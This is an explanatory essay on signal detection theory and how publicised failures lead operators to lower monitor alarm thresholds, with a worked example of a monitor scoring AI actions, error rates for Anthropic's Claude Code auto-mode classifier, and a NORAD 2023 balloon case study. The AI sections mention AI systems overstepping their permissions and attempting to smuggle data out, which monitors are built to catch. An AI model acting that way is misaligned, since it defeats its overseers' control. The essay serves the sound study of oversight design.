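# How publicised failures change the alarm thresholds of automated monitoring systems

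## Thresholds, sensitivity and the two kinds of error

An automated monitor scores each case and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. After a publicised failure, its operators can lower the threshold, which catches more real problems but also causes more false alarms. Do operators actually do this, how far should they lower the threshold, and how do the extra alarms affect the people who have to review them?

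Radar software has to distinguish aircraft from birds and weather, hospital equipment checks patients for a failing heart, and security programs search computer logs for break-ins. In recent years, AI developers have added monitors that score an AI system's actions to detect conduct the developer forbids. All of these monitors must give a yes-or-no answer based on uncertain evidence. Signal detection theory is the standard mathematical treatment of this problem.

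Signal detection theory came out of radar and sonar. Ashby and Wenger (2023), in *Statistical Decision Theory*, trace its basic vocabulary to the Second World War, when crews had to make decisions such as whether to drop a depth charge on a possible enemy submarine. In the early 1950s the Electronic Defense Group at the University of Michigan worked on the mathematics. Peterson, Birdsall and Fox (1954), in *The theory of signal detectability*, imagined an observer who must decide whether a varying voltage comes from noise alone or from a signal plus noise, and derived the best possible receiver for several such cases. Tanner and Swets (1954), in *A decision-making theory of visual detection*, applied the idea to people trying to see lights against a uniformly lit background, which brought it into psychophysics, the study of how sensations depend on physical stimuli. David Green and John Swets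 then developed it into a general account of how people detect stimuli and tell them apart (Acoustics Today, 2021), and their book *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics* (1966) became the usual reference.

### Four outcomes

A radar operator sees a blip on a noisy screen and must say whether it is a plane or just noise. There are four possible outcomes. Saying yes to a plane is a hit, and saying no to one is a miss. Saying yes to noise is a false alarm, and saying no to noise is a correct rejection.

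The same four outcomes apply when software gives the answer. A real case is whatever the monitor exists to find, and everything else is a harmless case. The hit rate is the share of real cases that raise an alarm, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that do. The other two rates follow from these, because the miss rate is one minus the hit rate and the correct rejection rate is one minus the false alarm rate.

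To an operator, a miss looks the same as a correct rejection because the system raises no alarm in either case. A false alarm reaches someone who can recognise it as false, but a miss usually comes to light only when the harm does, and sometimes never. So operators tend to have a good count of false alarms but a poor count of misses.

### Why no threshold removes both errors

*Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) explains the two kinds of error with a test for glaucoma, an eye disease that usually comes with high pressure inside the eye. In its simplified figures, healthy eyes have pressures from 0 to 40 units, and diseased eyes from 10 to 50. Curves showing how common each pressure is in each group therefore overlap between 10 and 40. A reading of 25 could come from either kind of eye, and measuring the pressure more carefully wouldn't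 show which.

A vertical line at 30 marks the threshold, and every eye at or above it is treated as diseased. The share of the diseased hump beyond the line is the hit rate, and the share of the healthy hump beyond it is the false alarm rate. Moving the line down to 20 catches more diseased eyes but also flags more healthy ones, because both humps have some area between 20 and 30. Moving it up lowers both rates. Either move reduces one kind of error and increases the other. Reducing both requires evidence for which the humps overlap less.

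The line is the threshold. Sensitivity, which is separate from the threshold, is how far apart the humps are. The usual measure is d′ ("d-prime"), the distance between the average scores of real and harmless cases divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores scatter around their average. Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* describes the simplest version of the model, in which both humps are normal (bell-shaped) curves of the same width. Rescaling the scores so that harmless cases average 0 with a standard deviation of 1 makes real cases average d′. At d′ = 0 the humps coincide and the score can't distinguish real cases from harmless ones. At d′ = 3 the peaks are three standard deviations apart and the humps overlap modestly.

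Nobody needs to see the humps in order to measure d′, because the two rates are enough:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. In Landy's example an observer says yes on 47 of 60 trials with a signal and on 21 of 60 trials without one. The hit rate is 0.78 and the false alarm rate 0.35, which gives 0.78 − (−0.39), or a d′ of about 1.17. (Medical writers use the word "sensitivity" for the hit rate itself. That is a different quantity, and it rises whenever the threshold falls.)

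In practice, sensitivity (d′) and the threshold mostly vary separately, so the model does more than redescribe the data. Ashby and Wenger report that, across thousands of applications, making a signal stronger or weaker mainly changes d′, while changing the rewards and penalties for each outcome mainly changes where observers put the threshold. An incident that frightens a monitor's operators is a change of the second kind, because it alters how much they mind a miss but not how well the score tells cases apart.

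### The ROC curve

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots a monitor's hit rate against its false alarm rate at every possible threshold, with sensitivity held fixed. It shows every combination of the two rates available to the operator. A very high threshold sits at the lower left, where almost nothing raises an alarm, and a very low one sits at the upper right, where almost everything does. A more sensitive monitor has a curve that bows further toward the upper left corner, with more hits at every false alarm rate. Lowering the threshold only moves the operator along the existing curve, so reaching a higher curve requires a better score.

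Swets and colleagues give an example from breast cancer screening. Suppose that radiologists recall women for further tests when the estimated probability of cancer reaches 5%, and that this catches 80 of every 100 cancers and wrongly recalls 20 of every 100 healthy women. If the radiologists lower the threshold to 2%, they catch 95 and wrongly recall 50. The formula gives a d′ of 1.68 for the stricter threshold and 1.64 for the more lenient one, so the test's ability to distinguish women with cancer from healthy women is almost the same. The rise from 80 to 95 comes from the lower threshold, though on its own it would look like an improvement in the test.

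The curve also flattens as it rises. Its slope at any point equals the likelihood ratio of the threshold score there, which is how many times more likely a real case is than a harmless one to produce exactly that score. Near the lower left the slope is steep, and a few more false alarms bring many more hits. Further along, each additional hit brings more false alarms than the one before.

A common one-number summary is the area under the ROC curve, which runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfection. The area is the chance that a randomly chosen real case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. For d′ = 3 that chance is 98%, but whether the monitor is excellent also depends on how rare real cases are, which the ROC curve leaves out.

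### A million AI actions

The curve doesn't show the base rate, the share of all cases that are real. In the screening example, the more lenient rule produces 30 more false alarms and finds 15 more cancers, or two extra false alarms per extra cancer, only if half the women have cancer. If one woman in 200 has cancer, the same change produces about 400 extra false alarms per extra cancer found.

In an example with figures invented to keep the arithmetic easy, a monitor scores 1,000,000 actions by an AI system, of which 100 are harmful. The scores follow the equal-width normal model with d′ = 3, so harmless actions average 0 and harmful ones average 3. The operator starts with a threshold of 2.27 (2.2675 before rounding), which is the best threshold under Landy's formula if a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms. The monitor catches about 77 of the 100 harmful actions. It also flags about 1.17%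 of the 999,900 harmless actions, which is roughly 11,700 false alarms.

Then one of the 23 missed actions makes the news, and the operator lowers the threshold to 1.5. The monitor now catches about 93, and false alarms rise to about 66,800. The table also shows a stricter and a looser setting.

| Threshold | Harmful actions caught, of 100 | False alarms | Precision | False alarms per extra catch, compared with the row above |
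|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 50 | 1,350 | 3.6% | – |
| 2.27 | 77 | 11,700 | 0.65% | 390 |
| 1.5 | 93 | 66,800 | 0.14% | 3,300 |
| 1.0 | 98 | 158,600 | 0.06% | 21,000 |

Precision is the share of alarms that are real cases. At a threshold of 2.27, about one alarm in 150 is real, and at 1.5, about one in 720. Lowering the threshold from 2.27 to 1.5 catches 16.5 more harmful actions on average and raises 55,100 more false alarms, or about 3,300 for each extra harmful action caught.

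The figure of 3,300 false alarms per extra catch is an average over the whole move from 2.27 to 1.5, and the number rises steeply as the threshold falls. A harmful action is ten times as likely as a harmless one to score exactly 2.27, but harmless actions outnumber harmful ones by 9,999 to 1, so only about one in 1,000 actions with that score is harmful. At 1.5, both kinds of action are equally likely to produce the score, so only about one in 10,000 actions with that score is harmful. The first step down from 2.27 therefore adds about 1,000 false alarms per extra catch, and the last step before 1.5 adds about 10,000.

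The percentage of actions classified correctly doesn't help with any of this. At a threshold of 2.27 the monitor classifies 98.8% of the million actions correctly, but a monitor that never raised an alarm would classify 99.99% correctly.

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson concluded that the false alarm rate limits what an intrusion detector can do far more than the hit rate does. He supposed a small installation that writes 1,000,000 log records a day and suffers two break-ins a day, each of which leaves traces in ten records, for a total of 20 suspicious records. Even a detector that caught all 20 would need a false alarm rate of about one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. If it caught only 70% of them at the same false alarm rate, the share of real alarms would fall only to 58%.

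The operator of the AI monitor could instead raise the threshold to improve precision, but for half of all alarms to be real, it would have to rise to about 4.26, where the monitor catches 10 harmful actions and misses 90. With harmful actions this rare and d′ at 3, no threshold gives both a high hit rate and high precision. A score that better separates harmful actions from harmless ones helps more than moving the threshold. At d′ = 4, a threshold of 2.27 would still give 11,700 false alarms but would catch 96 harmful actions. The d′ = 3 monitor catches fewer at a threshold of 1.5, with nearly six times as many false alarms.

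Error rates for one working monitor suggest that a d′ of 3 is about right. Claude Code is a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic, in which an AI system runs commands and edits files. By default, the tool used to ask users to approve these steps, but Anthropic explains in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that people stopped paying close attention to what they approved. The company built an automatic check to approve or block actions instead. According to gu-log's (2026) summary of Anthropic's tests, the first of the check's two stages wrongly flagged 8.5% of 10,000 real tool calls and missed 6.6% of a set of 52 real actions in which the AI system had overstepped. With the second stage added, false alarms fell to 0.4% and misses rose to 17%.

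The formula gives a d′ of about 2.9 for the first stage and 3.6 for the two together, so the second stage raised sensitivity as well as tightening the threshold. If Anthropic had reached 0.4% false alarms by raising the first stage's threshold alone, misses would have risen to about 41% under the model. These numbers are rough, since one extra miss among the 52 examples moves the miss rate by two percentage points. But 1,000 synthetic attempts to smuggle data out show a similar gain, from a d′ of about 3.5 to 4.2.

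The normal curves are the weakest part of the example. At low base rates the results depend almost entirely on the far right tail of the harmless hump. Real scores may have a fatter tail than a normal curve, which would produce more false alarms at a high threshold than the table shows. The two humps may also differ in width. Ashby and Wenger note that many measured ROC curves are lopsided in a way that fits a wider hump for real cases. Landy points out that humps of unequal width cross twice, and a single cut-off is then no longer the ideal rule, because very low scores also come more often from real cases. These differences would change the numbers in the table but not the direction of the trade-off, since lowering the threshold can only add alarms, and it adds them from both humps whatever their shape.

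### Three things people call a threshold

In the arithmetic above, the threshold is the score above which software raises an alarm (the score cut-off). Swets (1992) uses the word in this sense in *The Science of Choosing the Right Decision Threshold in High-Stakes Diagnostics*, for the point that turns evidence of varying degree into a yes or a no. In everyday use, people also apply it to the rule for sending a case to a human (the review rule) and the rule for acting on the case (the action rule). An operator can change any one of these without changing the others.

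Different responses to the same signal can have different thresholds. In the teaching example in Hanover College's *Signal Detection Theory*, a radar operator judges whether the dots on the screen are enemy aircraft and, if so, alerts the nearest air force base, which launches planes to intercept them. A nervous commander might want the operator to mark every doubtful dot, but call the base only about the clearer ones, and might launch planes for fewer still. Medicine routinely uses graded responses too. A suspicious mammogram can lead to more imaging, an earlier repeat examination or a biopsy, and Swets and colleagues note that one can set two or three thresholds on the same probability scale, one for each grade of action.

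Some systems use a single rule for raising an alarm and responding to it. When Claude Code's automatic check blocks an action, the block is both the alarm and the response, so a false alarm immediately interrupts legitimate work. Elsewhere, Anthropic keeps the two separate. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes a study of real use in May and June 2026, which drew on sessions that the company's safety pipeline had already flagged for review. The flag did not settle how severe a session was, and a model graded the sessions again on a scale from 0, for a fully reversible action such as overwriting a scratch file, to 10, for irreversible harm across a whole company.

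So a company's announcement that it has "lowered its threshold" can mean very little or a great deal. Suppose the operator in the example lowers the score cut-off from 2.27 to 1.5 but still sends reviewers only the cases that score above 2.27. The number of alarms in the log rises from 11,800 to about 66,900, but the reviewers see the same 11,800 cases as before, and nobody reads the log entries for the 16 or so extra harmful actions.

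## The North American radar filters in February 2023

After a Chinese balloon drifted across the United States in early 2023, the military command that watches North American airspace changed a filter on its radars. Within days, American fighters shot down three more objects, all of them probably harmless balloons. These events only partly fit the pattern of a miss followed by a lowered threshold and false alarms, because the command knew about the Chinese balloon before the public did, and the three later objects were real.

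The United States and Canada have run the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) together since 1957. An American general commands it and a Canadian general serves as deputy. In 2023 they were General Glen VanHerck and Lieutenant-General Alain Pelletier, and much of what outsiders know about the radar change comes from them.

### The Chinese balloon and the four before it

According to *Revisiting the February 2023 Incidents Concerning High-Altitude Objects over North America* (Glesby and Lackenbauer, 2025), the US command for the Indo-Pacific alerted NORAD on 27 January to a surveillance balloon north of the Aleutian Islands. The balloon crossed Alaska and western Canada, and on 31 January the crew of an Air Canada airliner reported a large balloon about 4,000 feet above them with something hanging from it. The next day, people in Billings, Montana, reported a big white circle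 in the sky. President Joe Biden ordered the military to shoot the balloon down, but only over water, because it was about 200 feet tall and its debris could have killed someone. An F-22 fighter destroyed it off South Carolina on 4 February.

Politicians in both countries criticised the delay. Mitch McConnell, the Republican leader in the US Senate, said the administration had "reacted at first too indecisively and then too late". The Canadian opposition's defence critic asked why NORAD hadn't acted sooner.

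On 6 February VanHerck admitted that NORAD had failed to detect four earlier Chinese balloons that approached or crossed the United States, one early in Biden's presidency and three under Donald Trump. He called this a "domain awareness gap", according to the transcript in Erickson's *Gen. Glen VanHerck, Commander, North American Aerospace Defense Command and United States* (2023). Intelligence agencies had identified the balloons afterwards from other sources.

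Unlike those four, the February balloon was not a miss in the strict sense. VanHerck told the same briefing that NORAD knew about it as it approached Alaska and had a good indication that it was for surveillance. He judged that it posed no physical military threat. Because it had committed no hostile act and shown no hostile intent, he had no authority to shoot it down on his own.

Venable (2024) goes further in *NORAD's Surveillance Capabilities and Responsiveness Are Sound*, arguing that US agencies tracked the balloon from its launch in China and warned NORAD on 27 January, and that NORAD, knowing where to look, picked it up on radars in Alaska on 28 January. The paper was written for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and blames Biden and the defence secretary for the whole affair. But VanHerck's account agrees with Venable's that NORAD detected the balloon before it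 reached the American mainland.

The failure that the public saw, a spy balloon over Montana, was at most a slow decision about a known object. The detection failures involved four earlier balloons, and the public heard of them only because of the new one. It's less clear whether the radars would have found the February balloon if operators hadn't known where to look, since they might have ignored its return. The earlier failures suggest that the radars might have missed this balloon too.

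### How a velocity gate works

A radar sends out pulses and picks up echoes from aircraft, but also from birds, rain and cars. An operator who saw every echo would have trouble finding the aircraft, so software discards most of them first. Speed is a convenient basis for filtering because the system can estimate it from the slight change in an echo's frequency when an object moves towards or away from the radar (the Doppler effect), and from the change in the object's position between sweeps. A velocity gate discards echoes from objects moving slower than a set speed.

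Filtering by speed works very well for NORAD's traditional targets, bombers and cruise missiles, which fly at hundreds of knots, far faster than birds or storms. A speed gate can therefore remove nearly all of the clutter without removing any bombers. Venable reports that the radars covering the lower 48 states can detect targets moving at 25 to 3,000 knots, and that NORAD's operators can adjust or remove the gates from their consoles. The radars could therefore detect many slow objects that the gate settings filtered out.

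A balloon drifts with the wind, so it is hardly faster than the birds and weather around it. In signal detection theory terms, speed is the score and the speed gate is the threshold. Sensitivity (d′) is very high for bombers but close to zero for balloons, so no setting of a speed gate alone can let in balloons and keep out birds. Small balloons are even harder to detect because they have a low radar cross-section, meaning that they reflect little of the radar's energy back.

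VanHerck described the change at a briefing with Melissa Dalton, the assistant secretary of defense for homeland defense, on the evening of 12 February. He said that a radar showing everything from zero speed up to about 100 would display far more information, and that NORAD had adjusted some of its gates to see smaller objects better, according to the transcript in Erickson's *Melissa Dalton Assistant Secretary of Defense for Homeland Defense and Hemispheric Affairs* (2023). He added that operators can also filter by altitude.

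Pelletier told the Canadian House of Commons defence committee on 17 February that NORAD had set up its sensors to find long-range aircraft and cruise missiles, according to the proceedings on openparliament.ca. After the Chinese balloon, NORAD reviewed its data and "tweaked" the filter to detect slower objects with a smaller radar cross-section. He warned that this change risked more false contacts, for instance from birds or windblown dust, and said NORAD was aware of the risk and would monitor it.

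Neither man gave the old or new settings or the number of extra contacts, so nobody outside NORAD can say how far it moved along its ROC curve. Glesby and Lackenbauer write that officials at the 12 February briefing said up to 98% of NORAD's raw radar data was not routinely analysed, but the transcript contains no such figure.

The timing suggests that the February balloon prompted the change. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in March 2023 that VanHerck had known about China's balloon programme since August 2022. When a reporter at the briefing asked why NORAD hadn't changed the gates in August, VanHerck answered that NORAD hadn't seen a need, and that it had learned from the February balloon how slow these craft were. Dalton added that the August information had come through intelligence channels, with much of it pieced together after the fact, and that this balloon was different because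 it had crossed the whole continental United States.

One possible explanation is that public embarrassment led NORAD to change the gates when private knowledge of the programme had not. But a week of tracking a real balloon also gave NORAD a record of how such a balloon appears on its own radars, which intelligence reports of old flights may not have provided. Pelletier's account of going back over the data fits this second explanation, though both may be true.

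### Three objects in three days

On 9 February ground radar picked up an object over Alaska, and NORAD sent two F-35 fighters to inspect it that evening. It was about the size of a small car and flew at 40,000 feet, a height that airliners use. On 10 February an F-22 shot it down over the sea ice near Deadhorse. Glesby and Lackenbauer write that the short winter daylight and the nearby trans-Pacific air routes hurried the decision.

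On 11 February another F-22 shot down a small metallic object over the Yukon, in north-western Canada, on the joint authority of Biden and the Canadian prime minister, Justin Trudeau.

NORAD took longer to locate the Lake Huron object. At 4:45 p.m. Eastern time on 11 February, its radars detected something about 70 miles north of the US border. F-15 fighters reached the area shortly before dark and found nothing. The radar operators then lost the track, which the civil aviation authority had never picked up, and NORAD called it an anomaly. Overnight an intermittent contact appeared further east, and by the next day it was over Wisconsin. VanHerck thought it was probably the same object but couldn't confirm it. At 3:42 p.m. on 12 February, an F-16 shot it down over the lake with its second missile, after the first missed.

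Fighters shot down four objects in eight days. VanHerck believed that neither NORAD nor the US command he also led had fired on an object in American airspace before then.

| Date | Place | Altitude | Description at the time | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 February | Off South Carolina | 58,000 ft | Balloon up to 200 ft tall | Chinese surveillance balloon |
| 10 February | Off northern Alaska | 40,000 ft | Silver-grey cylinder the size of a small car | No debris found |
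| 11 February | Yukon | 40,000 ft | Small metallic balloon with a package on a wire | No debris found; possibly a hobby balloon |
| 12 February | Lake Huron | 20,000 ft | Octagonal, with strings | Possible weather balloon; video shows a balloon |

The evidence about what the three objects were has built up slowly. A hobby club in Illinois lost contact with one of its "pico" balloons around the time of the Yukon shootdown. Glesby and Lackenbauer place its last transmission off south-west Alaska, with a projected path over the Yukon. Scientific American's *Did the Pentagon Shoot Down a Harmless Ham Radio Balloon?* (2023) describes the balloon as 32 inches wide, with a payload of 10 grams. The club had bought it for less than $15, and it was on its seventh trip around the world. The timing and projected path fit the Yukon shootdown, but without wreckage the evidence is circumstantial.

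There is more evidence about the Lake Huron object. Canadian police recovered a module on the lake shore from a company that sells weather-monitoring equipment, although a senior officer wrote that he wasn't certain it came from the shootdown. In May 2026 the Pentagon released an infrared video of the engagement. Trevithick (2026), in *We Finally See The Mysterious Object Shot Down By F-16s*, describes a roughly spherical object that has a line dangling below it and bursts as a balloon would. He also quotes Sean Kirkpatrick, a former head of the Pentagon's office for unidentified objects, who said in April 2026 that all three objects were balloons.

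The identity of the Alaskan object remains the least certain. In 2026, a Canadian general, Chris McKenna, told Trevithick's publication that an object, which seems to have been this one, was a white balloon belonging to "either research or a state actor".

### Whether the three were false alarms

Whether the three detections were hits depends on what counts as a real case. If NORAD's radars exist to find objects in the sky, all three were. Pelletier uses "false contact" to mean a bird or a cloud of dust, and NORAD has had many of those. VanHerck said that over the years it had sent fighters after tracks that turned out to be possible birds or weather, or that nobody could explain. A few days before the three shootdowns, he also sent Canadian fighters to look for a rumoured second Chinese balloon, and they didn't find one.

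If the radars exist to find threats, the same three detections were almost certainly false alarms. The radars correctly detected slow objects, and the mistake came afterwards, when people had to decide how dangerous those objects might be. The lower gate did not cause that mistake, because a balloon's speed doesn't indicate who owns it or what it carries.

VanHerck judged that none of the objects posed a physical military threat, and said he didn't expect the debris to change his mind. Dalton's reasons for shooting them down were that they flew near sensitive military sites and at heights where they could endanger airliners, and that nobody had been able to identify them.

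The fear that the objects were spying now looks mistaken. The danger to airliners is harder to judge, since a balloon at 40,000 feet is in the way of aircraft no matter who owns it. Venable says the objects were nowhere near busy routes. If the Yukon object was the Illinois balloon, it was also very light. One amateur balloonist interviewed by Scientific American compared that type of balloon to a party balloon with a penny taped to it.

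Above all, officials lacked a base rate for harmless objects at these altitudes. Dalton acknowledged on 12 February that companies and researchers fly them, but NORAD didn't know how many. A balloon expert at NASA, the US space agency, told Scientific American that three or four amateur pico balloons are travelling across North America on any given day. Weather services launch nearly 1,000 larger balloons a day worldwide, though these burst after a couple of hours.

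By mid-2024 NORAD was detecting about a dozen hobby or weather balloons a week, or some 600 a year. US officials have disclosed five Chinese surveillance balloons over about six years, which is less than one a year. On these rough figures, only about one in 700 of the balloons that the radars now detect would be a Chinese surveillance balloon. The true share could be higher, because NORAD missed four of the five and may have missed others that are still undiscovered. But it would have to be many times higher before a newly detected balloon was more likely to be a surveillance balloon than a hobby or weather balloon. These three objects were also far smaller than the Chinese balloon.

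### Filter, attention and the decision to shoot

Officials were cautious about attributing the shootdowns to the lower gate. Dalton said that the radar changes "may at least partly explain" the extra detections, and Pelletier said that the change had "probably" enabled them. VanHerck cited both the change and a "heightened alert" to look for such objects.

Closer attention could have made a big difference, because staff as well as software had been discarding slow objects. Steven Armstrong, NORAD's vice director of operations, described the old practice to the military news site Task & Purpose (*After dubious shootdowns, NORAD now checks with balloon hobbyist groups*). Staff looked at a track's speed and quality, and if the quality was very low and the track appeared alongside bad weather or migrating birds, they quickly dismissed it as an anomaly. More careful staff would find more balloons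 even with the gates unchanged. The Lake Huron object shows how this might work. Fighters had failed to find it and NORAD had called it an anomaly before operators noticed the new contact overnight.

The response also became faster. NORAD had known about the Chinese balloon for eight days before the F-22 shot it down. It had tracked each of the three later objects for roughly a day, and the Lake Huron one for just under 23 hours. When a reporter said the shootdowns seemed to be coming faster and faster, Dalton replied that officials were applying the same criteria to different objects. The Chinese balloon flew above airline traffic and was big enough to hurt people if it fell, whereas the later objects were small and flew lower.

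Her explanation is reasonable, but it doesn't rule out a looser rule for shooting objects down, which a week of criticism for waiting too long could easily have produced. Venable alleges that Biden had the three balloons shot down to distract from his inaction over the first, but he offers no direct evidence of that motive.

So the score cut-off, how carefully people reviewed weak tracks and possibly the rule for acting all changed within about two weeks, and public information does not show how much each contributed. One way to find out would be to run the radar recordings through the old gates and see which of the three objects would have gone undetected. On 12 February, VanHerck promised to check the data for signs of earlier objects that NORAD had missed. Glesby and Lackenbauer's review, nearly three years later, reports no result from that check.

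The change also made ordinary objects in the sky look like an attack. On 13 February Trudeau told reporters that there was "some sort of pattern" in the four objects and that he had reason to believe it was no coincidence. The detections did have a common cause, but it was most likely NORAD's change to its radar filters. Glesby and Lackenbauer note that Trudeau never corrected the remark. Few people noticed when his defence minister told a parliamentary committee in March that nothing indicated that the three later objects belonged to a state.

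### The charge of overcorrection

Biden (2023), in *Remarks on the United States Response to Unidentified Aerial Objects*, gave the official assessment on 16 February that the three objects were most likely balloons belonging to private companies, hobbyists or research institutions. Nothing suggested a link to China's programme or to any other country's surveillance. He also said that there was no evidence of a sudden increase in the number of objects in the sky, and that the military was seeing more of them partly because of changes it had made to its radars.

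Two weeks after politicians had accused Biden of doing too little, reporters asked him whether he had overreacted and whether political pressure was to blame. He left without answering. Bruce McClintock, who led space research at the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, said the administration had probably "overcorrected" in the three shootdowns. In The Hill's *How China's spy balloon spurred a rapid shift in US sky patrol*, he also warned that the smaller the objects operators set their sensors to detect, the more false alarms they are likely to get, and that no country has unlimited capacity to look.

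The officials replied that they had acted out of "an abundance of caution", a phrase that Dalton and Biden both used. They couldn't identify the objects or rule out surveillance, and they could shoot them down without hurting anyone. VanHerck pointed out that the pilots could see little because they were flying fast jets past very small, slow targets. John Kirby, the White House's national security spokesman, said the government would learn from the three events.

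The reply justifies the radar change better than it justifies firing the missiles. NORAD can't tell a spy balloon from a weather balloon if it can't detect slow objects at all, and the four earlier flights had shown that it was missing some. Lowering the gate was a sensible first step, but without a count of the false contacts, outsiders can't tell whether NORAD went too far.

Shooting at whatever appeared on radar is harder to defend, even given what officials knew at the time. They knew that harmless balloons flew at those heights and that these objects weren't weapons, and they didn't know how common such balloons were. Bringing down three objects took four missiles, which cost about $400,000 each. Canadian searchers then spent six days looking for debris across 3,000 square kilometres of the Yukon mountains and found none. However, nobody was hurt, and one of the objects might still turn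 out to have belonged to a foreign state.

Biden said that the military had followed "established parameters", but in the same speech he told his staff to draw up sharper rules that would separate objects likely to pose a risk from those that weren't. He kept the new rules classified so that adversaries couldn't use them to evade detection. He also ordered an inventory of unmanned objects above the United States, better detection of them, and new regulations for people who launch them.

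The affair helped NORAD make its case for better sensors, which VanHerck had requested for years. In March 2023 he told a conference that the balloon had been "a great opportunity" to get some attention, and that the people in Congress who control spending now wanted to talk to him.

### Finding out whose balloon it is

NORAD kept looking for slow objects but changed how it responded when it found one. In February 2024 its fighters intercepted a balloon over Utah at about 43,000 feet. The balloon was made of shiny plastic film, with a small cube-shaped box underneath. NORAD and the civil aviation authority decided that it couldn't manoeuvre and posed no danger to aircraft or national security, so the fighters did not shoot it down, and ground radars tracked it until it drifted out of US airspace overnight. A year earlier, a pilot had fired on an object over the Yukon that may well have been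 the same sort of balloon.

By June 2024 NORAD could sometimes check an unknown radar track without sending fighter jets. Armstrong told Task & Purpose that before February 2023 the command had never looked at balloon-tracking websites, where hobbyists follow their balloons by radio. Staff first searched Google for such sites, then asked hobbyists which others to check. When an unknown track appears, they now compare it with the balloons listed on several of these sites.

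In late April 2024 this produced a match. NORAD reached the owner, who confirmed that he had launched the balloon and where, and concluded that it was harmless without sending any aircraft. NORAD could identify the balloon because it had a second source of information, although the gates were no better at telling balloons apart than before. Other monitors can use this remedy too.

Armstrong also said that staff now examine weak radar returns more fully before dismissing them. As a result, NORAD began detecting about a dozen hobby or weather balloons a week, though it still couldn't estimate the total number in the air. Glesby and Lackenbauer, writing in December 2025, take their figure from the same interview but give it as "dozens".

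Their main lesson for air defence is that NORAD must be able to tell unconventional threats from harmless objects, or its responses will look disproportionate. They also criticise Canada's government for leaving the public to guess, and say the gaps in radar coverage still need to be closed, with new over-the-horizon radars among the planned remedies.

The websites don't show spy balloons. They can only identify harmless balloons, and only those with a working tracker. The missing Illinois balloon had one. If it was the object that the F-22 shot down on 11 February, anyone at NORAD who had known where to look could have found a likely explanation for the object before the pilot fired.

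## How far one incident should move a threshold

After the Chinese balloon incident, NORAD lowered its speed gate, the speed below which its radars filter out objects. Outsiders can't tell whether it lowered the gate too far. Judging that requires a best setting to compare with. In signal detection theory, the best threshold is the one with the lowest expected loss, given the system's sensitivity (d′), the base rate, and the losses from a miss and from a false alarm. An incident is a reason to move the threshold only if it changes the operator's estimate of one of those inputs.

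### The best threshold

For a case with a score of x, the expected harm of staying silent is the chance that the case is real times the harm of a miss. The expected harm of an alarm is the chance that the case is harmless times the harm of a false alarm. The monitor should raise an alarm whenever silence has the higher expected harm.

Bayes' rule supplies the chances. The odds that a case is real, once the score is known, equal the odds beforehand, p/(1 − p), times the likelihood ratio of the score. Here p is the base rate. Rearranging the comparison of costs gives a rule: raise an alarm when the likelihood ratio exceeds

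β = [(1 − p) / p] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss]

With equal-width normal curves, the likelihood ratio at x is e^(d′x − d′²/2). Setting that equal to β and taking logarithms gives the threshold:

threshold = d′/2 + ln(β)/d′

Maniscalco, Charles and Peters (2024), in *Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory*, give the same rule but measure scores from the midpoint between the two curves, which removes the d′/2. They define the cost of a miss as how much worse it is to miss a real case than to catch it, and the cost of a false alarm as how much worse it is to flag a harmless case than to leave it alone.

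In the running example, 100 of 1,000,000 AI actions are harmful, so (1 − p)/p is 9,999. If a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, β is about 10 and its logarithm is 2.30. With d′ at 3, the best threshold is 1.5 + 2.30/3, or 2.27. If harmful actions become ten times as common, β falls to about 1, its logarithm is about zero, and the best threshold is 1.5. The best threshold also falls to 1.5 if a miss becomes as bad as 10,000 false alarms. So the operator who lowered the threshold from 2.27 to 1.5 after one bad news story was right only if the story justified a tenfold increase in the base rate, the relative harm of a miss, or their product.

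More generally, when cases are rare enough that the odds nearly equal the base rate, multiplying either quantity by k lowers the best threshold by ln(k)/d′. At d′ = 3, a doubling lowers it by 0.23, a tenfold rise by 0.77 and a hundredfold rise by 1.54.

The same news affects a weak monitor much more than a strong one. The table starts from the example's base rate and costs and shows the effect of making a miss ten times as costly.

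| d′ | Best threshold, before and after | Real cases caught | Harmless cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.80 → 0.50 | 4% → 69% | 0.25% → 31% |
| 3 | 2.27 → 1.50 | 77% → 93% | 1.2% → 6.7% |
| 4 | 2.58 → 2.00 | 92% → 98% | 0.5% → 2.3% |

When d′ is 1, the score contains so little information that the best threshold depends almost entirely on base rates and how bad each kind of error is. The monitor should flag almost nothing before the change and nearly a third of all items after it.

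A threshold is also best only for a particular goal, as Maniscalco and colleagues stress. An operator who wanted to classify as many actions correctly as possible would count both kinds of error equally. The threshold would then be 4.57, and the monitor would catch about 6 of the 100 harmful actions.

Doctors often state the rule as a probability instead. The monitor raises an alarm when the probability that a case is real exceeds the cost of a false alarm divided by the sum of the costs of a false alarm and a missed case. In the example, that cut-off is 1 in 1,001, or about 0.1%. The base rate is not in this formula because the probability already includes it. So if a monitor reports accurate probabilities, news that real cases are more common should raise those probabilities, and only news about costs should change the cut-off.

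We can also use this form to work backwards from a threshold to the costs it implies. In the breast screening example from Swets and colleagues, a radiologist who recalls women at a 5% chance of cancer treats one missed cancer as equal to 19 needless recalls. At 2%, the figure is 49. Moving from 5% to 2% therefore makes sense for a radiologist who now thinks a missed cancer is about 2.6 times as bad as they did before.

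*The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two threshold probabilities of disease for a doctor who can treat, test or do neither. The doctor does nothing below the lower threshold, tests between the two, and treats without testing above the higher one. An incident could justify testing more people without justifying treating more of them.

### The argument for lowering it

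After a publicised miss, the case for a lower threshold usually rests on some mixture of three premises:

1. The miss shows that real cases are more common than the operator thought.
2. The miss shows that misses cost more than the operator thought.
3. The threshold caused the miss, so a lower one would have prevented it.

A higher base rate or a higher cost lowers β, so either premise alone is enough, as long as the score can detect the cases in question. The formula doesn't include the claim about cause. Even the best threshold misses some real cases, and a slightly lower setting would always have caught the one in the news, but that doesn't make the lower setting better.

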